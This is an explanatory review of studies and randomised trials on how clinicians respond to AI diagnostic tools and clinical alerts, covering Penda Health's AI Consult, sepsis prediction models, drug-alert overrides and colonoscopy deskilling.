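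Schlicker's results give a rough idea of real rates. In the last block, all of the AI's answers were wrong, and people corrected 58% of them. If they corrected errors at the same rate in the first block, they must also have replaced about 16% of the AI's right answers with wrong ones to reach 81% accuracy. Reviewers with those rates would improve the results of an AI that was less than about 78% accurate and worsen those of a more accurate one. The true rates probably changed between blocks, and doctors who can gather new facts should do better than people who hear the same recording again.

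Recent AI systems score well above this level on some tests. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO, and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). An earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, explains the test. A doctor or an AI starts with a short summary of a patient and has to ask for further details. A separate "gatekeeper" model holds the full case and reveals a finding only in answer to a specific question. MAI-DxO makes a language model play a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses and choose what to ask next.

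Microsoft's AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) notes that the doctors were generalists. In a hospital, they could refer many of the hardest cases to specialists, but the study didn't test specialists.

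If these results carry over to hospitals, a generalist would rarely help by replacing the AI's diagnosis with their own. Reviewing the AI's diagnosis could still help, because recognising a bad answer may be easier than finding the right one. The study compared physicians with the AI but didn't have them review its answers, so it provides no estimate of c or d.

### From a diagnosis to a treatment

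Graders can look up the correct diagnosis for a written case, but the right treatment also depends on its possible harms and what the patient wants, as the earlier calculation with action thresholds showed. An AI that diagnoses 83% of cases correctly may be better or worse than a doctor at helping a patient choose a treatment. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft's simulations did not establish treatment quality or patient outcomes.

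The test cases are also unlike most alerts. Each case from the New England Journal of Medicine has a difficult diagnosis to find, while many sepsis alerts concern patients who don't have sepsis. A system that is excellent at identifying rare diseases could still recommend treatment for too many patients who don't need it.

The studies also leave out the timing of treatment. Microsoft's benchmark scores accuracy and the cost of visits and tests. A doctor gets no credit for starting antibiotics before the cause of a fever is certain, although that might be the right decision on the ward. The physicians in Everett's study proposed further investigations as next steps, but not treatments.

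Written cases also leave out part of a doctor's work, because the relevant facts have already been gathered into a page of text. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a more realistic setup, in which the AI made suggestions while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient. The paper mentions signs of over-reliance there too.

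Doctors are not necessarily better than AI at deciding what to do. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI reasoning model partly on records of real emergency patients. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, and did well at both diagnosis and decisions about managing care. The advantage of having doctors choose may therefore lie less in clinical reasoning than in learning what the patient wants and noticing what the record leaves out, which written cases don't test.

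Direct evidence on treatment is scarce. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, only 26 were about treatment decisions or planning, and only four of those evaluated patient outcomes, such as the number of asthma attacks or survival from sepsis.

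## Randomized trials of AI alerts in patient care

Trials in clinics and hospitals supply some of this missing evidence, because researchers can follow real patients after staff act on an alert or ignore it. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the AI at random, so the groups with and without it should otherwise be similar. In every trial described here, people chose the response to the alert. None compared their choices with an automatic response, so the results show how much an alert helps when a person decides, but not whether software would have decided better.

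### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, a health worker with a three-year diploma who diagnoses and prescribes but is not a doctor. AI Consult, a tool in Penda's electronic patient records, checks the officer's work during the visit. Whenever the officer finishes a field such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the prescription, the tool sends the record so far to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.

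A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell, which the officer can open or ignore, means a moderate concern. A red pop-up, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing, means a possible danger to the patient. The officer can then change the plan or leave it. The officer therefore commits to an answer before seeing the AI's feedback, much as in cognitive forcing.

Only red alerts interrupt, because officers who face too many interruptions start to ignore them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda arrived at this design. In early tests, too many red alerts concerned missing details of the patient's history, so the designers relaxed the rule that triggered them. Acknowledging one red alert could also set off another check and another pop-up. But a version with only red alerts did not flag moderate problems,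 and without the green tick, officers waited in case an alert was coming.

The designers also tried running the check only when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult. The researchers assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants telephoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or being harmed by an error such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Family doctors judged each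 possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (adjusted odds ratio 0.77). The groups drew their patients from different mixes of clinics, which could explain why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other group, and the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at some clinics for reasons unrelated to the AI, the raw percentages are misleading.

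The adjusted figure doesn't establish a benefit either, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08. Agweyu and colleagues translate this into a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or were hospitalized, too few to compare.

The officers' notes did improve. Expert reviewers read the records of 2,000 visits, and officers with AI had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnosis and for their treatment plan. The reviewers judged what officers had written, and the software let officers copy parts of the AI's suggestions into the record, so better ratings may not mean that officers made better decisions. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* nevertheless presents the result as an improvement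 in decisions.

The researchers found less evidence of improvement when they counted particular decisions. Officers gave antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients when they had AI and 79% when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Officers in both groups also diagnosed and treated high blood pressure, and recognised malnutrition in children, at similar rates. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed modest gains. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents per patient that the language model cost.

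### What officers did about 1,000 red alerts

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 71.6%.

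A reader could easily take that last figure to mean that experts disagreed with 71.6% of the refusals. It actually covers all 1,000 responses, including those of officers who did what the AI advised. The counts in the paper's flow diagram separate them:

| What the officer did | Cases | Justified | Unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
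| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |

About two-thirds of the unjustified responses came from officers who had followed part of the advice. Outright refusals were less common, but the expert panel agreed with only 18 of the 232 (8%).

By the panel's standards, officers would have done much better to follow every red alert. Those standards may be too favourable to the AI. The experts could see its advice when they judged the officer, and earlier experiments found that advice can sway doctors. They also worked from the written record, so they couldn't know what an officer had seen or heard but not typed in. Typing in the relevant information did not always prevent a questionable alert either. In the survey by Korom and colleagues, one officer complained of red alerts about injections given to patients who, according to the notes, were vomiting everything they swallowed.

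Cases where officers followed only part of an alert's advice are even harder to interpret. If an alert advises a blood test, a different drug and a follow-up visit, an officer who only changes the drug may have prevented most of the harm. The review did not link the officers' responses to their patients' outcomes.

Software could not have taken over these choices either, because one common reason for a red alert was missing vital signs, which someone has to measure. Penda's realistic alternative to letting officers dismiss red alerts freely would be a stricter procedure, such as first asking for a reason or a second opinion.

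*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study, suggests that people can be poor at separating good advice from bad. It examined 1,469 visits from 2024, when officers had to press a button to get the AI's opinion. Physicians judged 115 of the AI's answers to contain potentially harmful advice, and 67 of those (58%) affected the final record. Officers acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

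Part of the difference between 58% and 22% may reflect officers' reluctance to change course rather than a preference for bad advice. When the researchers reviewed the AI answers that raised major safety concerns, they found that the AI had mostly failed to correct a mistake, for instance by endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. Officers could follow such advice by leaving their plan as it was, whereas following good advice usually meant changing it.

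### Coaching officers to act on alerts

Before the randomised trial, Korom and colleagues studied a partial rollout of the same tool, covering 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had given AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which officers had the AI, rated the records of 5,666 visits. From March onwards, officers with the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper.

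The software also ran silently for officers who couldn't see its alerts. This let the researchers compare how often visits in each group ended with a red alert unresolved, which Penda called the "left in red" rate. At first it was 35–40% in both groups, so showing officers the alerts had made almost no difference to whether they fixed the problem.

Penda's managers reviewed the alerts, found them mostly sound, and began what the paper calls active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool. Coaches contacted officers who rarely acted on it, and managers praised those who used it well. Each officer also received their own left-in-red rate and a ranking against other officers, which surprised many of them. The left-in-red rate fell to about 20% among officers with AI and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

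The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, to 13% afterwards. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because during the first month Penda's engineers also fixed a delay that had made alerts arrive too late to be useful. Officers also seem to have learned from the alerts. In the AI group, the share of visits in which the first check of any field came back red fell from 45% to 35%. But the officers who left the most alerts unresolved slipped back towards the end of the study, despite the ranking.

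Ranking officers by unresolved alerts is risky because they can clear a red alert without improving care, by rewording the note or following wrong advice. The colours were also an imperfect guide to quality, and an officer who takes a green tick as approval will miss many mistakes. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert, but also in 34% of those that ended with a green tick. For the choice of tests, the colour had no clear relation to errors.

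Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the rollout, and one patient died in each group. In the group whose alerts were hidden, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after the software had produced several red alerts recommending a closer check of the heart and lungs. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died. The software had recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing.

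Korom and colleagues thought both deaths might have been prevented if officers had received the alerts and followed them. However, the infant died during the first month, when red alerts did not appear reliably and Penda was not yet recording whether officers acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the officer saw the warning. Neither death is therefore clearly a case of an officer considering a correct alert and wrongly rejecting it. The AI's advice did not create a new danger for the patient in any of the 12 reports.

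### Why fewer errors may not change outcomes

AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 13% in one study but didn't clearly reduce treatment failures in a later trial at the same clinics. Both results can be correct. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 14 visits. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that officers without AI made a treatment error in about 57 of every 100 visits, by the reviewers' standards. In the later trial, treatment failed in about two of every 100 visits. Most errors therefore didn't lead to a failure within two weeks, probably because many common illnesses get better whatever the treatment.

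If treatment errors caused half of all failures and AI prevented 13% of that half, failures would fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to 18.7. The trial had only enough patients to detect a fall from 20 to 10, so it would almost certainly have missed an effect of this size. It would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

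Trials can also miss harm that appears years later, such as a stroke caused by untreated high blood pressure, or harm to other people, such as from the resistance that needless antibiotics encourage. Patients may also prefer the wrong treatment. In the rollout, 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate medicine later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they had got the medicine they felt they needed. An officer who correctly refuses an antibiotic may therefore look worse on any measure that counts further visits.

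The trial may also have understated the tool's effect. It began four days after the rollout study ended, in largely the same clinics, so some officers in the group without AI had probably used AI Consult already and may have kept habits they learned from it. The trial added no incentives to act on alerts, although alerts had little effect without them during the rollout.

But the rollout may have overstated the effect. Its reviewers, like those in the trial, judged care from the notes, and officers with AI wrote longer ones. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters with AI and 490 without it. Some of the apparent errors in the group without AI may have been good care that the officer didn't write down. The reviewers also agreed only modestly about which visits contained an error.

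### A stethoscope that most practices stopped using

AI Consult runs automatically, but other detectors work only when someone chooses to use them. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 205 general practices in the UK to receive AI stethoscopes or continue as usual. The device records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical signals, and software then reports whether it detected signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) or valve disease. Clinicians decided which patients to examine with it, and patients flagged for heart failure then had a blood test and a heart scan.

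After a year, practices with the AI stethoscope had not diagnosed heart failure at a higher rate than practices without it (rate ratio 0.94, confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The practices with the device had about 702,000 registered patients and used it for 12,725 examinations. After 12 months, 70% of them had stopped using it or used it only infrequently, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. In Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, the researchers said that the device added steps to appointments and connected poorly with the practices' electronic records.

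Patients examined with the stethoscope were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients who weren't. This may show what the device could achieve if clinicians used it more, but the trial randomly assigned practices, and clinicians then chose which patients to examine with it. A doctor who already suspects heart failure has more reason to use the stethoscope, and would have diagnosed some of those patients without it.

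Two-thirds of the patients flagged for heart failure did not have it, a positive predictive value of about one-third. A false alarm led to some worry, a blood test and perhaps a scan, so the action threshold for following up a flag was low. The same positive predictive value would be alarming if each flag led straight to a drug. The main obstacle came before any alert, when busy doctors decided whether to use the detector. AI Consult's first version had a similar weakness, since officers had to request its output and did so in only about 60% of visits. The heart failure trial's main outcome was the number of diagnoses, so it provides no direct evidence that patients lived longer or felt better.

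### Warnings that a hospital patient may die

The most encouraging results come from hospitals. CONCERN, an early-warning system from Columbia University and its partners, estimates how worried nurses are about a patient. Nurses who notice a small change, such as paler skin, tend to check on the patient more often and write more in the record. The software detects these patterns and updates a green, yellow or red icon every hour. Every nurse and doctor on the patient's team can see the icon in their patient list and open it for details, but it doesn't interrupt them.

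*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 74 units in four American hospitals either to show the system's icon or not. Staff chose every response, and the hospitals' rules for dealing with a worsening patient stayed the same. Over 60,893 hospital stays, patients on units with the icon had a 35.6% lower adjusted risk of death, went home sooner and developed sepsis slightly less often, but their risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 25% higher. The extra transfers suggest that the warnings changed what staff did, perhaps by prompting them to move patients while treatment could still help.

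NEJM Journal Watch reports unadjusted death rates of 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it. These match the trial's count of patients whose first serious event was death. The analysis stopped following patients after their first such event, so it did not count the death of someone who went unexpectedly to intensive care and died there. Units with the icon had more of these transfers, so the uncounted deaths may explain some of the difference. The group without the icon also included 12 intensive care units, compared with nine in the other group. The researchers adjusted for time in intensive care, but the raw percentages don't include that adjustment.

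An AI alert based on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, also appears to have saved lives. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, studied 15,965 patients of 39 physicians in Taiwan. The AI used each patient's ECG to estimate their risk of death. The trial randomly assigned individual patients to an alert group or a control group, and physicians received warnings only about high-risk patients in the alert group. The physicians still had to work out what was wrong and what to do about it.

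Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others, or about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The confidence interval for the relative risk runs from 0.70 to 0.99, so the true benefit could be very small. Most of the difference came from patients whom the AI had rated high-risk, and these patients received more intensive care if they were in the alert group. Lin and colleagues say they can't fully explain how the alerts reduced deaths. Several of them may profit from the software's use outside Taiwan's military hospitals. Theirs was the only randomised trial in the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* to report a reduction in deaths as its main result.

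A similar alert had no such effect when doctors did not change the care they gave. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, an AI checked ECGs for signs that the heart was pumping weakly. The natural next step is an ultrasound scan of the heart, but patients in the alert group had scans at about the same rate as the others (17.1% and 17.3%). Death rates were also nearly equal, at 4.3% and 4.5%.

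Older trials had already shown that accurate warnings may not improve patients' outcomes. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* (2013), 10.4% of the patients whom the software flagged died, compared with 1.2% of those it didn't flag. But alerting nurses to the risk changed neither deaths nor transfers to intensive care. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* tested sending such alerts to a rapid response team, the specialists whom ward staff call when a patient is getting worse. About the same share of patients were transferred to intensive care with the alerts (17.8%) as without them (18.2%).

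These trials differ in too many ways to tell why CONCERN was more successful. Its warnings reached the whole team instead of one nurse or one specialist group, and they drew on the nurses' own observations, which may have made them easier to believe. Alerts may also help more when the next step is obvious. After a warning that a patient might die, staff still have to find the cause, but for a heart attack caused by a blocked artery, there is a standard procedure to open it. The review *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial of 43,234 patients in which an AI looked for this kind of heart attack on the ECG and alerted staff. In the emergency department, the median time from arrival to the procedure was 82 minutes with the alerts and 96 minutes without them.

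## Hospital records of how staff respond to alerts

Penda's clinics used coaching and rankings to get officers to act on red alerts, but most hospital alerts come without either. Hospital logs show how often staff follow alerts in ordinary use, and researchers can read the patients' records afterwards to judge whether staff were right.

### Drug alerts and overrides

Hospitals' longest record of staff responses is for drug-safety alerts, which appear when a prescription may clash with a patient's other drugs, allergies, age or kidney function. Most of these alerts use fixed rules instead of machine learning. The doctor usually has to click to continue, so the system can log every override.

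Doctors have long overridden most of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies with override rates from 46% to 96%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) calculates an average override rate of 79.8% for alerts about drug interactions. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that staff overrode 98% of 850,672 medication alerts in 2023.

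Pharmacists or doctors usually judge whether an override was right by reading the patient's record and applying a set of criteria. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, they agreed with 29% to 100% of overrides. For drug interactions alone, the range was 0% to 95%. Some of this spread must come from the criteria, because each research team wrote its own. Reviewers within a team nearly always agreed with each other.

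Only five of the 23 studies checked whether patients came to harm, and all five found that harmful drug reactions were more common after inappropriate overrides. In one, set in intensive care units, the odds of a possible or definite reaction were about six times as high after inappropriate overrides as after appropriate ones. That doesn't prove that following the alerts would have prevented the reactions. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025), a review of mostly randomised trials, found that interaction alerts modestly changed prescribing but did not significantly reduce harmful interactions.

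### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose a doctor receives 100 alerts, 10 of which point to a real danger. A careful doctor follows those 10 and overrides the other 90. A tired doctor follows 10 at random and overrides the rest unread, including about nine of the 10 that point to a real danger. Both override 90% of their alerts, so we can't tell good judgement from fatigue by the override rate alone.

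Reviewing the overrides is of limited help. About 81 of the tired doctor's 90 overrides were correct because most of the alerts were false, so a reviewer would approve about 90% of these overrides. The two doctors differ most in the share of real dangers they dismissed, which was about 90% for the tired doctor and zero for the other. To measure that share, reviewers also have to examine the alerts that doctors followed.

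*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* examined both alerts that doctors overrode and alerts they did not. Reviewers read 382 cases, including 200 overrides, and judged only 28 of the 382 alerts clinically relevant. Even if all 28 were among the 182 alerts that doctors did not override, the other 154 were irrelevant. Following an alert is therefore not proof of good judgement either. The researchers chose drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts, so alerts in general may be more useful than these.

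Override rates can also mislead hospitals that compare types of alert. In the same intensive care study, staff overrode 97% of alerts about kidney function, and reviewers agreed with 87.5% of the overrides they examined. Staff overrode 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, but reviewers agreed with 14.3% of those overrides. The type of alert that staff overrode least often had the largest share of overrides that reviewers disagreed with, though these were few in number.

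Some logs are detailed enough to show that doctors respond to some alerts differently from others. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down common painkillers. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a drug before and 4% when the patient had not. They seem to have treated earlier use as evidence that the patient could tolerate the drug. That may be reasonable, although some harms of these painkillers appear only after long use.

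In other cases the alert itself is faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompted doctors to check a new patient's medicines if they opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it, so it made sense to override the alert.

Researchers often treat a high override rate as a sign of alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a measure of fatigue, which was the number of alerts. Three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in the share of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. This would help distinguish cases where doctors have stopped paying attention from cases where the alerts were never useful,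 but nobody can calculate it from clicks alone.

### More alerts, fewer responses

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians' software sent drug alerts as well as reminders about care such as vaccinations and cancer screening. For each extra reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. The typical clinician received 3.2 reminders a visit. If the extra reminders caused the drop, adding one more per visit would reduce the total number accepted by about 8%, because clinicians would receive 4.2 reminders but accept them at only 70% of the old rate.

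The cause is uncertain, because the study compared clinicians who differed in other ways, including how ill their patients were. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, although Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which responses to a new alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so acceptance of those had little room to fall.

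These results suggest removing alerts, starting with repeats. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese university hospital that removed two unpopular types, one about powerful drugs and the other about prescriptions for seven or more drugs. Together they had interrupted doctors about 13,000 times a month. In a survey before the removal, with a 25% response rate, 76% of respondents had called prescription alerts useful, but 55% admitted that they sometimes dismissed them unread.

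Takizawa and colleagues describe prescribing as unchanged in their summary, but their analysis shows that the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, more than chance would easily explain. The alert had warned doctors that the hospital would receive less money for such prescriptions, so it may have influenced a few doctors even though they disliked it. The researchers observed no harm to patients from the change.

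A hospital can also make alerts harder to dismiss. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%. The three levels covered different problems, so the wording and extra clicks don't explain the whole gap. When an alert stops nearly every prescription it flags, the people who wrote the rule have made most of the decision. That is defensible for a drug that could kill the patient and has a safe alternative, but much riskier for a rule that produces as many irrelevant alerts as the rules above.

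### Sepsis warnings

Unlike a drug alert, which responds to something the doctor has just done, a sepsis warning is supposed to detect what the doctor hasn't noticed. The Epic Sepsis Model, built into a widely used American records system, often failed to do so. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them.

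At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model flagged only 33% of patients with sepsis. It still flagged 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those flags were correct. Most of the correct flags were of little use because doctors were already treating the patient. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, so a doctor who checked all 6,971 flagged patients could have sped up treatment for about one in 38.

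*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later study at the same university, helps to explain this. It measured how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. The model did so about 62% of the time when the study counted scores up to the point where the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It did no better than chance when the study counted only scores from before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, for example by ordering a blood culture. The model had apparently been detecting the doctors' own suspicions, and an alert adds little when it returns a suspicion to the doctor who already had it. CONCERN deliberately does something similar with nurses' worries, but it passes them on to the rest of the team.

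Epic released a revised model in 2022. According to STAT, it relies less on doctors' antibiotic orders, and Epic advises hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Both changes address known faults. Local training also means each hospital has to test its own version, because good results elsewhere may come from an effectively different model.

TREWS, the Johns Hopkins system, did much better in two studies from 2022. In *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, Henry, Adams and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 82%. Doctors and other senior clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those as sepsis. Suchi Saria, who led the work, founded a company that licenses the software.

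The sensitivities of 82% and 33% aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different hospitals and different definitions of sepsis. Even experts struggle to say when sepsis begins. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) cites a study at three hospitals in which people reading the same records agreed on the starting time in only 36% of cases. A model can therefore look better or worse depending on whose starting time researchers use.

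The other TREWS study, *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022), covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the software flagged before they had received antibiotics. After adjustment, patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had a risk of dying in hospital 3.3 percentage points lower than those whose alert was not.

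Patients whose alerts got prompt answers may have had better prospects from the start, so their lower death rate doesn't show that prompt answers save lives. Suppose 100 patients have obvious sepsis, of whom 12% die, and another 100 have confusing symptoms, of whom 22% die. Doctors quickly confirm 80 of the obvious cases and 40 of the confusing ones. Even if quick confirmation has no effect, 15.3% of the patients with quick confirmations will die, compared with 19.5% of the rest. That gap of about four points is slightly larger than the one in the study.

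Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, but only using what staff had recorded. Slow responses may also come from wards with too few nurses, where all care is slower, so the study could overestimate the benefit of responding quickly. It could also underestimate that benefit, since doctors may respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death. Prompt treatment probably helps some patients, but the study can't show how much of the 3.3 points is due to it.

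Other hospitals have changed who receives the warning. In Sepsis Watch, a rapid response nurse reviews the software's output and contacts the treating team if necessary. Nguyen and colleagues report that patients got antibiotics sooner under this arrangement. They also describe five emergency departments that added automatic monitoring, nurses to guide each case, and specialists available by video. Staff then completed the recommended set of early sepsis treatments for 78.3% of patients, up from 68.4%. The departments introduced all three changes together, so the software may account for only part of the improvement, and these percentages don't measure survival.

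More monitoring can also cause problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from devices worn by patients. In 30 of them, the effects were mainly negative, such as extra work and interruptions. Some staff ignored the alarms or switched them off.

### Detection without AI after AI arrives

Alert logs can't show whether doctors notice less without software helping them. A study of four Polish colonoscopy centres looked for this loss of skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves, and the doctor decides whether to remove them.

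The centres introduced this kind of AI at the end of 2021 and then used it for some examinations but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

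The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less attentive without it. An earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues (2022) gives this some support, because doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when AI was marking growths.

But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that colonoscopies in the study, counting those done with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived. Busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose their skill within three months. The patients may have differed too, although Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

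In examinations with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. AI usually raises detection in trials, so a general change in workload or patients could plausibly explain the drop. Alternatively, doctors may have become less attentive in every examination, with AI making up only part of the loss. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could randomly assign some doctors to work with AI for several months and then test all the doctors without it.

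If the effect is real, it strengthens Bainbridge's case for regular practice without automation. It also complicates the common view, which assigns noticing problems to the machine. The Polish doctors still chose what to remove, but they may have lost skill at noticing.

### Why doctors say they dismiss alerts

Many systems ask doctors to give a reason for an override. Poly and colleagues found that the most common answer is "will monitor", which may describe a considered plan or just be the quickest button to press. In *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025) found that usefulness and fit with daily work affected clinicians' use of a system at every stage after a hospital introduced it. Interviews can give more detail than recorded override reasons. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing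 Factors in Hospitals* (2026), the same group asked 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals how they experience alerts.

Many of the doctors recognised an alert from its title or layout and dismissed it without reading the rest. They often considered this efficient and not tiring, but it is risky because alerts about allergies and drug interactions can look alike. Others found alerts tiring because they had to work hard to understand them. Response time alone therefore cannot distinguish expertise from inattention in a fast click, or careful thought from confusion in a slow one.

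Doctors also often complained about the timing of alerts. One described opening a patient's record for a specific purpose and being asked to update the resuscitation plan. Night shifts and ward rounds made the problem worse, as did distractions from pagers, phone calls and WhatsApp messages. Some doctors didn't know how to respond to alerts correctly because nobody had taught them. New doctors also learned to dismiss alerts by watching their colleagues do it.

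Several of the reasons concerned who was responsible for the alert more than the alert itself. Doctors gave low priority to alerts that went to a whole team, since "if it was sent to everyone, it's everyone's job". They paid more attention to alerts about medicines for patients going home, for which they felt personally and legally responsible. Sending a sepsis warning to more people may therefore make each of them less likely to act, unless the hospital names one person who must respond.

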